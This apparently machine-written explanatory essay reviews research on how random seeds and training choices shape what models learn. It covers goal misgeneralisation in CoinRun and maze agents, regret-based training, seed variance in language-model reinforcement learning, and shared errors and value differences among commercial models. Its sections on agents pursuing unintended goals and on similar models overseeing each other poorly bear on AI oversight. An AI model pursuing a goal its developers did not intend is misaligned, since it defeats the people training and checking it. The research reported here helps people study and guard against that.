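An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Two corridors lead to the same reward, and the agent starts with one token for each. On every attempt it draws a token at random, takes the matching corridor, and adds another token for that corridor after receiving the reward. Over many attempts the left corridor's share of the tokens settles, but the final share is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent. One run in five therefore ends up taking one of the corridors more than 90 per cent of the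 time, though neither is better. Real training algorithms partly counteract this, for example with a small bonus for varied behaviour.

### A coin that moved

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal that served as well as the intended one in training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations. It distinguishes goal misgeneralisation from a failure of capability, in which the agent gets stuck or acts aimlessly.

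The best-known example from Langosco and colleagues uses CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In all 100,000 training levels, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

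An agent that ignores the coin will run into it fairly often. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and found that the agent collected the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 levels. A crude program that only moved right, sometimes jumping, collected it in 55.50 per cent. The agent's small advantage may come only from avoiding monsters and lava better. In one level, the agent jumped against the end wall indefinitely with the coin in plain view behind it.

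Langosco and colleagues found that agents went for the coin much more reliably when it was in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels, and that more variation helped further. Variation was less effective in a related game in which a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. The cheese was always in the top right corner at first, and the agent learned to go to the corner. This habit persisted when the cheese was placed at random within a region around the corner, until that region was quite large.

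The CoinRun behaviour was consistent across several seeds, so the runs converged on an unintended goal. As in the two-weight model with a penalty, comparing them would not have revealed the problem.

However, the network's two outputs had learned different things. The actor, which chooses actions, had learned to move right, while the critic, which estimates how much reward will follow, had learned to value being next to the end wall. The critic's estimates were highest near that wall, and whether a coin was present made no discernible difference. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable. If the actor had been following the critic's estimates, the agent would have stopped at the wall, but it carried on through in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall.

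### A line, a gem and a thousand agents

Another of their experiments became the basis for a much larger study of seeds. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, excluding trials where the red line blocked the way. The agent seemed to have learned to seek the colour rather than the shape.

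Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, noticed two flaws in this test. The agent sees a shrunken picture, and the shrinking erased the line about half the time but the gem only about a fifth of the time. The line and the gem were also slightly different shades of yellow. Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler version with small mazes, no dead ends and pure colours. A training run took about 40 minutes on a graphics chip instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents and test them on more than 10 million episodes.

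In most of their experiments, they trained 100 agents with different seeds and tested each on the same 1,000 new mazes. They measured competence by the average number of steps an agent took to reach either object. A trained agent took about 4 steps, and one moving at random took about 96. They measured preference by how often the agent reached one object before the other.

An agent that always heads for the same object will sometimes cross the other one first because it is on the way. To allow for this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested an agent with a yellow line and an invisible object. The agent stepped on the invisible object about 20 per cent of the time, so they treated a score of 80 per cent as a full preference.

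The seed determined both the agent's starting weights and which mazes it trained on, though all the mazes came from the same generator. The study does not separate the effects of the two.

Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, while several had no preference but remained competent. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek gave the same 100 agents a green line instead of the red one, many preferred the line and others still preferred the gem. With a blue line, some agents lost much of their competence. A researcher who tested only the red line would have concluded that the seed hardly mattered.

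### Seeing yellow through red or green

The explanation that Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose depends on how computers store images. Each picture reaches the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so a yellow line appears in both of those grids, or channels. On a black background, the objects appear as follows:

| Object | Red channel | Green channel |
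|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the training target) | Visible | Visible |
| Yellow gem | Visible | Visible |
| Red line | Visible | Invisible |
| Green line | Invisible | Visible |

An agent can find the yellow line through either the red or the green channel and earn the same reward. If it relies on the red channel, it cannot detect a green line and goes for the gem. If it relies on the green channel, it can detect the green line and may go for that instead. Only the background textures, which contain unequal amounts of the two colours, favour one channel over the other during training. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that these textures explained why the red and green lines gave such different results.

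They trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds to check. The results for the red line and the green line became much more alike, as expected. When they offered the agents both lines together, the agents divided roughly evenly. Many had no strong preference, which suggests that they had learned to use both channels.

If this explanation is right, individual agents that prefer a green line to a red one should rely on the green channel, where the red line is invisible, so they should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. They generally did, and the first preference accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in the second, though Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected a closer relationship.

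The choice of colour channel does not explain all of the results. An agent that used only the green channel would see the green line and the yellow gem as equally bright, so a strong preference for the line must also depend on something else, such as its shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents to find a red line on a black background. Because this line is visible in only one channel, they expected the agents to generalise in the same way. But when they offered these agents a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued the line and half pursued the gem. The yellow line looks exactly like the training target in the red channel, so agents relying on that channel should have chosen it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek say they cannot explain this result. The seed therefore probably influences several things, including the choice of channel.

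### One agent in 512

To look for rare behaviour, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to find a white line. The line is visible in all three channels, so there are more ways to solve the task. They tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 mazes per pair, and searched the results for outliers.

Of the 512 agents, only Agent 439 was highly competent and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Two others did not favour the white line from their training over a yellow one, apparently because they ignored the blue channel. Another was highly competent in every test but had no colour preference. Agent 2875 did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue, and strongly favoured purple lines.

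Agent 2875's breakdown was a failure of capability, whereas Agent 439 was competent but had an unusual preference, which is more worrying. Each test used 1,000 mazes, so such strong preferences are very unlikely to come from luck in the choice of mazes. One agent seemed to prefer cyan to yellow, yellow to purple, and purple to cyan, but all three preferences were so weak that Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute the cycle to chance. They are probably right, since a search through thousands of measurements will turn up some oddities of this sort. A single case among 512 gives only a rough idea of how often such agents arise.

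### Whether these preferences are goals

The 80 per cent benchmark gives a reason to doubt that these preferences are goals. It comes from a test in which the second object was invisible, so an agent that fully prefers the gem to the green line gets the same score as an agent that cannot detect the line. If the channel explanation is right, many of the agents could not detect the line, so they were not choosing the gem over it.

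Langosco and colleagues offer a formal test for whether an agent has a goal. It compares how probable the agent's path is if the agent was trying to reach some location with how probable it is if the agent was a "device", following a fixed rule that chooses each action from what is directly in front of it. Goal misgeneralisation requires that the path be more probable under the goal explanation and that the agent still earn little reward. They tried the test on artificial paths across a grid. A path that led efficiently to the goal's old position was millions of times more probable under the goal explanation, while a path that mostly wandered at random was about 20 times more probable under the device explanation.

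The test distinguishes misdirected competence from incompetence, but not a goal from a perceptual shortcut. A maze agent that takes the shortest route to the gem because it cannot detect the line would pass. Langosco and colleagues also say the calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments.

Changing what an agent can detect, while keeping the objects and the route the same, would provide better evidence. If adding a little red to the green line made an agent switch to it, the original choice depended on perception. If the agent clearly detected both objects and kept heading for the same one when that object was out of sight or the usual route was closed, the word "goal" would be more appropriate. The permeable wall in CoinRun was a similar test because it removed the barrier that made two possible goals look the same.

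Researchers can also check whether an agent's choices fit together. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colours, then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. They gave every object a score and assumed that the chance of an agent choosing A over B was

1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A)).

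If A's score is 1 point above B's, the agent should choose A 73 per cent of the time. If B's score is also 1 point above C's, it should choose A over C 88 per cent of the time. Scores fitted to some of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs. Training did not require this consistency, because the agents never had to choose between two rewarded objects during it.

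A consistent ranking is still weaker evidence than it seems, because a detector that responded most strongly to red crosses, less to blue crosses and least to black rings would also produce one. Shape usually affected these agents' choices more than colour did. The original gem experiment suggested the reverse, so the preference for colour doesn't hold even across maze agents. Brown and Young trained only one seed for each sequence of training goals, so their results don't show how much the rankings would vary between repeated runs. They also found that preferences from an early training stage could survive a later one.

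The CoinRun and maze agents have goals in the behavioural sense used so far, but this is a weak sense of the word. Moving right while dodging monsters is close to a fixed habit, and a trained agent could cross the small mazes in about four steps. None of the experiments shows that an agent represents an outcome and plans how to reach it.

### Training on the levels an agent handles worst

The ambiguity comes from training levels that reward two kinds of behaviour equally. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this ambiguity by changing which levels an agent trains on. They call a level "distinguishing" if the best behaviour for the unintended goal can score poorly on the intended one, as in a maze where the cheese is far from the corner.

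Standard training maximises the average reward, so rare mazes that distinguish one goal from another have little effect. Suppose reaching the cheese is worth 1, and the cheese is in the corner in 999 of every 1,000 mazes. An agent that always goes to the corner scores at least 0.999 on average. Real training stops slightly short of perfection, so it may well stop at an agent like this.

The alternative is based on regret, the difference between the best possible score on a level and the agent's actual score. If V(π, θ) is the average reward that behaviour π earns on level θ, the regret is

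G(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ),

where the maximum is over every possible behaviour π′. The agent that runs to the corner has no regret on 999 of the mazes, but can have a regret of 1 on the last. In minimax-regret training, an adversary picks the levels on which the agent's regret is highest, and the agent learns to reduce it. The adversary will therefore keep choosing mazes with the cheese elsewhere until the agent learns to follow the cheese.

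Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this works in an ideal case. An agent that can observe the whole level could in principle act optimally on each one, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. If training brings worst-case regret within ε of zero, the agent's regret is at most ε on every level, and so also on any mixture of levels it meets later. Training on average reward gives no such guarantee, because an agent that fully pursues the wrong goal can still be within ε of the best average if distinguishing levels make up at most ε of the training levels.

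They then compared the methods in three maze games. In the game where the cheese was usually in the corner, standard training produced the wrong goal unless about 10 per cent of the levels were distinguishing, while all the regret-based methods succeeded with 1 per cent. The most advanced method, which altered levels and calculated regret exactly, generalised well in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels they tried, down to 1 in 100,000.

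Outside such simple games, researchers usually cannot calculate regret exactly, because that requires knowing the best possible score. With estimated regret, the same method did worse than standard training in a game of keys and chests, where the estimates were poor because the agent rarely reached high scores by chance. Regret-based training also cannot help if the agent never sees a level that distinguishes between the possible goals. This was the case with the yellow-line mazes, since no training maze separated shape from colour or one colour channel from another. The adversary would have needed a way to create mazes that did, and the designers would have had to decide which object should earn the reward.

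The amount of missing information can be very small. In a test by Armstrong and colleagues, their system examined unrewarded CoinRun levels and proposed two possible reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person could then choose between them by looking at two pictures. After further training on the chosen function, the agent collected the moved coin in 71.70 per cent of levels, up from 59.13 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues work partly at a company that owns the method.

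### Reinforcement learning in language models

Differences between runs also matter in reinforcement learning studies that don't examine goals. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) measured how the uncertainty in an average score shrinks as researchers add seeds in *CRAX*, a set of simulated robot-control tasks. It shrank quickly up to five seeds and slowly after that, so they used ten seeds in most of their experiments.

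Developers now also use reinforcement learning to train language models, usually after pretraining and some fine-tuning. Mendi and Bent (2026) point out in *Why2Speak* that many recent studies compare reward functions using only one run of each.

In their own experiment, even the direction of an effect depended on the seed. They trained Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, to decide whether to speak up in a group conversation or stay silent. The model writes out its reasoning before deciding, and they wanted to know how much the content of that reasoning affects the decision. They counted how often the decision changed when they cut the reasoning off halfway, and how often it changed when they replaced the reasoning with meaningless filler of the same length. If the content matters, filler should change more decisions than cutting does. Before reinforcement learning, filler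 changed 40.3 per cent of decisions and cutting changed 27.7 per cent, a gap of 12.6 percentage points.

After reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct decisions, three seeds gave gaps of 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110. Each was statistically significant when Mendi and Bent treated the test conversations as the sample. A researcher with only the first or third run would have concluded that the content of the reasoning helped keep the decision from changing, and one with only the second, the opposite. Three other runs, with an added reward for depending on the reasoning, gave 0.080, 0.110 and 0.063. The added reward could seem to increase or reduce the gap, depending on which runs one compared.

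Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, used a larger sample to find where such variation comes from. They took a 35-billion-weight agent that operates websites and trained it to correct particular mistakes. One mistake was failing to click a filter on a job site. Five training runs to correct it succeeded on 81, 24, 86, 0 and 76 per cent of the test screens. They then varied the sample of training data and the seed on each of three tasks. The seed accounted for at most 10 per cent of the variation. On the hardest task, the choice of training data accounted for 48 per cent, and much of the rest came from differences between runs with the same data and seed.

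Ten runs on that task seemed to fall into two groups, with about a 30 per cent chance of landing in the worse one, though the statistical evidence for two groups was weak. Some of the corrections also used ordinary fine-tuning on examples instead of rewards. The division of causes is still relevant to the maze study because the seed also chose the training mazes, so part of what looks like an effect of the starting weights may come from the data.

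Other recent studies report little variation between seeds. In *MLToolBench* (2026), three seeds of a 35-billion-weight agent trained for machine-learning work succeeded on 46.8 to 48.8 per cent of familiar tasks and 42 to 44 per cent of unfamiliar ones. Three nearly identical runs of a smaller agent in *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) scored within 2 points of one another on both kinds of task. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which studies models that write code, reports standard deviations across three seeds of about 0.5 points or less for models with 32 billion weights and 0.7 to 1.0 points for those with 7 billion. The proportions of different kinds of failure were also similar across seeds.

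Three runs are too few to establish that the true spread is small. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* calculates that the standard deviation of 4.4 points across its three fine-tuning runs is compatible with a true value from 2.3 to 27.7. By the same calculation, an observed standard deviation of 1 point could reflect a true one of about 6. The studies that found consistent results also either started all their runs from the same fine-tuned model or compared only task performance. Nearly all the maze agents were competent too, and their differences appeared only when they had to choose between two objects that they had never needed to tell apart in training. None of these language-model studies gave its agents such a choice.

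## Commercial language models from different developers

Researchers compared the language-model agents in those reinforcement learning studies mainly by how often they succeeded. For commercial models, such as Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT series, researchers have also examined which mistakes the models make and what they do when two aims conflict. These models form a natural experiment. Each developer chooses its own data, architecture and training stages as well as its own seeds, so the models differ in many more ways than the Pythia or BERT runs did. But these factors all vary at once and developers keep most of the details secret, so when two models agree, outsiders cannot hold the data fixed and change the rest to find out why.

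### Similar answers to open questions

Many requests to language models have no single right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 such requests from real conversations and gave 100 of them to more than 70 models, 25 of which they discuss in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times, with settings that encourage variety. The team used a text encoder to turn every answer into a vector, then measured the cosine similarity between vectors.

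The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, and OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 0.81, and both described a phone case using the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Repeated answers from a single model were often only slightly more similar, with an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases.

Jiang and colleagues note that answers to unrelated requests have a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, 2026) object that almost any two sensible answers to the same request would score higher than this, because they share a topic and a format. Using answers from 43 of the original models, they compared pairs that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity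 was 0.70 to 0.72, about the same as the lowest average similarities between models.

Some excess similarity remained. Between 20 and 32 per cent of the different-idea pairs scored above 0.8, depending on how Schaeffer and colleagues separated the ideas. In one of the original tests, 61 per cent of pairs did, but that test measured repetition within single models, so it is weak evidence about similarity between different developers' models.

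Answers to "Write a metaphor involving time" were more clearly concentrated. A river appeared in 90 per cent of the answers from the 43 models. With a nearly identical prompt, it appeared in about 80 per cent of answers from 15 newer models made by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may simply reflect a human habit. Neither team has human answers to compare with the models' answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

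Models that favour the same answer can also be capable of producing others. Schaeffer and colleagues asked the 15 models for metaphors about twelve topics, then repeated the requests with added instructions, such as to write as a poet known for startling imagery. With the most effective wordings, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent, although more answers became hard to classify.

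### Mistakes in common

On questions with a right answer, two good models will agree often whether or not they have anything else in common. If their accuracies are a₁ and a₂ and their mistakes are independent, they will be right together or wrong together on a share of the questions equal to

a₁·a₂ + (1 − a₁)·(1 − a₂).

If two models make unrelated mistakes, they are expected to be both right or both wrong on 50 per cent of questions when each has 50 per cent accuracy, and on 82 per cent when each has 90 per cent accuracy. Agreement therefore rises as models improve, even if their mistakes remain unrelated.

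To avoid this problem, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, considered only the questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often they chose the same wrong option. They used the results from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice tests:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if models chose wrong options at random |
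|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Sharing a developer raised agreement by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on Helm. These effects are much smaller than the excess over chance, so most of the excess agreement also appears between models from different developers. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for developer and architecture. One pair on Helm, from Google and the company Writer, chose the same wrong answer 99.9 per cent of the time, though the researchers knew of no public connection between the two. The match is so close that the two may share a base model, which outsiders could not confirm.

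In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) instead subtract the agreement expected from the models' accuracy alone. Their measure has the same form as Cohen's kappa but also uses the probability each model gives to each option. In a simplified example, two models each answer 90 per cent of four-option questions correctly. If the models were independent, they would choose the same option on 0.9 × 0.9 + (0.1 × 0.1)/3, or about 81.3 per cent, of the questions. If they actually agree on 90 per cent, their score is (0.90 − 0.813)/(1 − 0.813), or about 0.46.

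Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Models in the more accurate groups were more similar to each other. This matters when developers use one model to check another, because the checker may miss mistakes it would make itself. In a separate test, models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the team controlled for accuracy.

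### Shared errors or hard questions

Accuracy is still an incomplete baseline because some questions are harder than others. Suppose two models each get 90 per cent of the easy questions right and 10 per cent of the hard ones, and a test contains equal numbers of both. Each model's overall accuracy is 50 per cent, so the formula predicts that they will both be right or both be wrong on half the questions. But if their mistakes are independent among questions of the same difficulty, the expected figure is 82 per cent for the easy questions, the hard questions and the whole test.

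Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the two leaderboards with this in mind. Nikhil Garg had also worked on the original study. They treated each answer option as a separate item that a model can classify correctly or incorrectly, and set the probability that model j classifies item i correctly to

σ(aᵢ·θⱼ + dᵢ).

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the item is, aᵢ is how strongly ability affects success on it, and σ converts any number into a probability. A tempting wrong option therefore counts as a hard item. With this baseline, the excess agreement shrank substantially, and some strong positive correlations became slightly negative. Goel and colleagues had considered difficulty a minor factor because similarity rose only slightly on harder questions in their data.

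The correction can also hide real similarities between models, because it estimates each question's difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models share a misconception, the question just looks hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models appeared almost unrelated, but correlations emerged as other companies' models were added. They also prove that a baseline with enough hidden factors can account for any pattern of agreement. They leave open whether the Helm models agree more than question difficulty explains, but conclude that the more varied models on Hugging Face do share some structure. The Hugging Face models formed two groups that seemed to reflect who had built them, and neither overall accuracy nor strength in particular subjects explained the split.

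The reason learners choose a wrong option also matters when judging what training must produce. An ambiguous question may mislead almost any learner, but only learners trained on the web will pick up an error repeated across it.

Shared errors limit the benefit of combining models' answers, whichever explanation is right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the vote often did not select it.

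Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which 20 firms each used a randomly assigned model to rank the same applicants, then interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants received no interview from any firm. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3 per cent. That baseline is easy to exceed, though, because firms that all judged merit perfectly would interview the same people and leave out 75 per cent.

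Two models' errors can be highly correlated even if their forecasts are unrelated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about future events. It defines a model's error as its predicted probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. The errors of different models correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. Two forecasters who knew nothing and chose probabilities independently around 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of 20 points, could have errors that correlate even more strongly. If half of the events happened, the shared outcome would contribute a variance of 0.25 to both errors and each forecaster's own noise would add 0.04, giving a correlation of 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04), or about 0.86.

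### Differences in character

Developers increasingly publish model specifications or constitutions, documents that set out how their models should behave, and use them in training. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, tested what models do when the principles in such documents conflict. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, then had language models write requests in which serving one value in a pair meant sacrificing the other. In one request, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve costs.

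Twelve models answered the requests: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale from 0 (strongly opposing a value) to 6 (strongly favouring it). The researchers scored every answer on this scale and measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores. Of about 300,000 requests, more than 220,000 produced significant disagreement between at least two models, and more than 70,000 produced it among most of them. These numbers don't measure how often the models differ in ordinary use, because the researchers wrote the requests to be divisive.

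Many of the differences were between companies. Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility, OpenAI's models efficiency, and Gemini emotional depth. When a user asked for the code for a homework assignment, three Claude models offered to help the user work it out instead. When an undecided voter asked which presidential candidate to choose, GPT-4.1 named Joe Biden and Grok 4 named Kamala Harris. Other values, such as business effectiveness, did not divide clearly by company, although some models expressed them 4.5 times as often as others.

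The evidence that models from the same company share a character is strongest for Anthropic and OpenAI. The study included only one model each from Google and xAI, so its results can't separate those developers' influence from the peculiarities of the individual models. The study also relied heavily on Claude, drawing its list of values from Claude's conversations and using Claude 4 Opus to identify the values that distinguished each model's answers. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic.

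Models from the same company also disagreed. OpenAI trains its models to follow a published specification. Zhang and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 check whether answers from five OpenAI models, including o3, followed it. In the scenarios where the five models disagreed most, all five answers failed 9.7 per cent of the time, compared with 0.7 per cent where they disagreed least. The researchers found that many of these failures involved rules that contradict each other or allow several readings. This resembles underspecification, because the models behave differently where their instructions leave the answer open. But the five models differ in size and design, so the result does not show how much of the disagreement comes from the seed.

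More recent studies, which describe values in broader terms, find more agreement. *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026) gave eight models forced choices between ten basic values. All eight ranked universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) and security among their top three, and all put either hedonism or power last. But four, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek, ranked universalism first, and the other four, including GPT-5 Nano and Gemini, ranked security first. Only Grok 4.1 Fast had self-direction in its top three.

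*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) also finds that most leading models come closest to the same human value profile, which lies at the edge of the normal human range. But the models differ widely in how far they deviate from people. By the paper's measure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 deviates 22 per cent more than the human baseline, and Gemini 2.5 Pro deviates 186 per cent more. Models can therefore share a broad ordering of values and still act differently when two highly ranked values conflict.

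### Guessing when the answer is unknown

Models from different developers also differ in how often they give a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult factual questions. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among responses that were not correct, including those in which the model declined to answer. If two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, one with a rate of 88 per cent gives about 35 wrong answers and declines 5 times, while one with a rate of 48 per cent gives about 19 wrong answers and declines 21 times.

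Artificial Analysis (2025) measured the higher rate for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro Boast Best-in-Class Multimodal Reasoning* gives the lower rate for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 3 Pro also had the highest share of correct answers on the test at the time, so a model can lead in accuracy and still guess often.

The rate measures a model's policy about when to answer, not how much it knows. A model that declined every question would score zero. The lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* is 1 per cent, from MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. Two models that know the same facts could have opposite policies, and a test that counts only correct answers would not detect the difference.

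### How independent the developers are

Developers do not work fully independently, so similarities between their models are weaker evidence that many different training setups converge. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) notes that developers train on overlapping public text, build on common base models or imitate one another's outputs, and evaluate their models with the same tests. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) argues that company and architecture names are poor guides to whether models will fail independently.

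Correlation greatly reduces how much each extra model adds. If every pair among n models has a correlation of ρ on some quantity, their average is only as informative as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

independent models. With 15 models and a correlation of 0.5, this comes to fewer than two.

Overlapping training data is the simplest explanation for similarities between models. If thousands of web pages repeat a false claim, models trained on those pages will tend to learn it. They would then share the error even if training on other text could produce very different models. The same applies to the river metaphor. Shared errors are therefore poor evidence for Huh and colleagues' hypothesis, which attributes agreement between models to the world that the text describes.

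Developers can also copy from one another, deliberately or not. In distillation, a developer trains one model to imitate another's outputs, which passes on the original's phrasing and mistakes along with its skills. Text written by language models also spreads across the web and enters later training sets. Jiang and colleagues suggest that shared data and such contamination may explain the similar answers they found, but say the causes are unclear because developers keep training details secret. The experiments by Tang and colleagues showed that even sequences of numbers can carry a preference from one model to another.

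After pretraining, many developers train their models to give answers that human raters prefer. If raters at different companies like polite, cautious and neatly organised answers, separately trained models will learn to produce them. Goel and colleagues found that the link between accuracy and similar mistakes was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, which is consistent with this stage making models more alike. That effect would help explain why models have similar default answers but can still vary them on request.

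Hardware limits which designs developers try. The chips they use are fastest at multiplying large blocks of numbers, which suits transformers. A design that needs a different kind of calculation may be too slow to train at scale, even if it would learn well, so nobody finds out how its mistakes would compare with a transformer's. It is unclear how much this matters for shared errors. In a preliminary analysis, Goel and colleagues found that even Mamba, a rather different architecture, might not make models much more diverse.

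Researchers also read the same papers, move between companies, start from proven recipes, and judge success by the same benchmarks. Developers then release the models that do well and discard many of the rest, so the public sees a selected sample. A shared habit can persist because the benchmarks reward it. Artificial Analysis (2025) argues that tests which count correct answers without penalising wrong ones encourage models, and the companies training them, to attempt every question. When the firm introduced its AA-Omniscience benchmark, all but three of the models it tested were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. This common fault may come more from how the field scores models than from anything inherent in training a network.

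Differences between developers' models must also be interpreted carefully, because companies create some of them on purpose. If one company trains its model to teach students and another trains its model to give users whatever they ask for, the models' different responses to the homework question reflect those policies and don't show what would happen if either company repeated its training with a new seed. Zhang and colleagues list pretraining data, later training data and specifications as possible sources of the characters they observed, but their comparison cannot separate the effects of these from chance.

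Differences between models are more informative than similarities about how wide a range of models training can produce. If two models weigh the same values differently, that range must include both, whatever made them differ. If two models are similar, the range may be narrow, or developers may have explored only one part of a wide range.

Google's models suggest that hallucination rates can change substantially between one developer's releases. Gemini 3.1 Pro guessed much less than Gemini 3 Pro, which nearly always guessed. Its hallucination rate was 38 percentage points lower, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Google may have changed many things between the two models, so this one comparison cannot show how much of the drop came from those changes and how much from the random seed.

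## Why repeated seeds probe only a small part of what training can reach

When two developers' models differ, the cause could be the seed or any of the developers' choices. Most of the experiments on Pythia, BERT and maze agents ruled out the developers' choices by changing only the seed. Each of those experiments therefore sampled only models that a single training setup can produce, which may be a small part of what training can reach.

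### What a new seed leaves fixed

Apart from the starting weights, the order of the data and sometimes the training levels, a new seed normally leaves everything alone, including:

- the source of the training data and the way the developer filtered them
- the encoding of the inputs as numbers
- the architecture and size of the network
- the loss function or reward
- the optimiser, the step sizes, any penalties and the length of training
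- the order of the training stages
- the pretrained weights, in most fine-tuning experiments

The developer also sets the range from which the starting weights are drawn. When Das and colleagues trained image networks with plain SGD, changing that range changed average accuracy by 26 points.

### Measuring one input in different units

In the two-weight model described at the start, the starting weights determined the output on the unfamiliar input (1, −1). If a developer always starts from (0, 0), so that the seed can change only the order of the data, every run finishes at (0.5, 0.5) and outputs 0 on (1, −1), no matter how many seeds the developer tries.

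Now suppose another developer records the first input in feet instead of yards, which multiplies it by 3. The model's output becomes w1·3x1 + w2·x2. The slope of the error with respect to w1 is now three times its slope with respect to w2, so every step changes w1 three times as much. Starting from zero, w1 therefore always equals 3·w2. A perfect fit requires 3·w1 + w2 = 1, which gives

9·w2 + w2 = 1, so w2 = 0.1 and w1 = 0.3.

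In terms of the original inputs, the weights are 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 and 0.1, and the output on (1, −1) is 0.8. Dividing the first input by 3 has the opposite effect:

| First input multiplied by | Effective weights | Output on (1, 1) | Output on (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | (0.1, 0.9) | 1 | −0.8 |
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | (0.9, 0.1) | 1 | 0.8 |

Small random starting weights would hardly change this. If each weight started between −0.01 and 0.01, the outputs on (1, −1) would stay within 0.02 of 0 in the original setup and within 0.024 of 0.8 with the tripled input. However many seeds they tried, neither developer would see an output close to the other's.

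The variance of a result Y across all runs has two parts:

Var(Y) = (average variance within a setup) + (variance between the setups' averages).

Repeating one setup measures only the variance within it. If the three setups in the table are equally common, the average variance within a setup is 0 and the variance between setups is (0.64 + 0 + 0.64)/3, or about 0.43.

Starting from zero, gradient descent on such a linear model finds the perfect fit with the smallest weights. Gunasekar and colleagues show that this still holds with random batches or with momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. But which fit has the smallest weights depends on how the developer writes the model down. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of writing each weight as the square of a trained number. Gradient descent from very small starting values then favours the solution with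 the smallest sum of weights instead of the smallest sum of squared weights. With the tripled input, this solution puts nearly all the weight on the first input, and the output on (1, −1) approaches 1.

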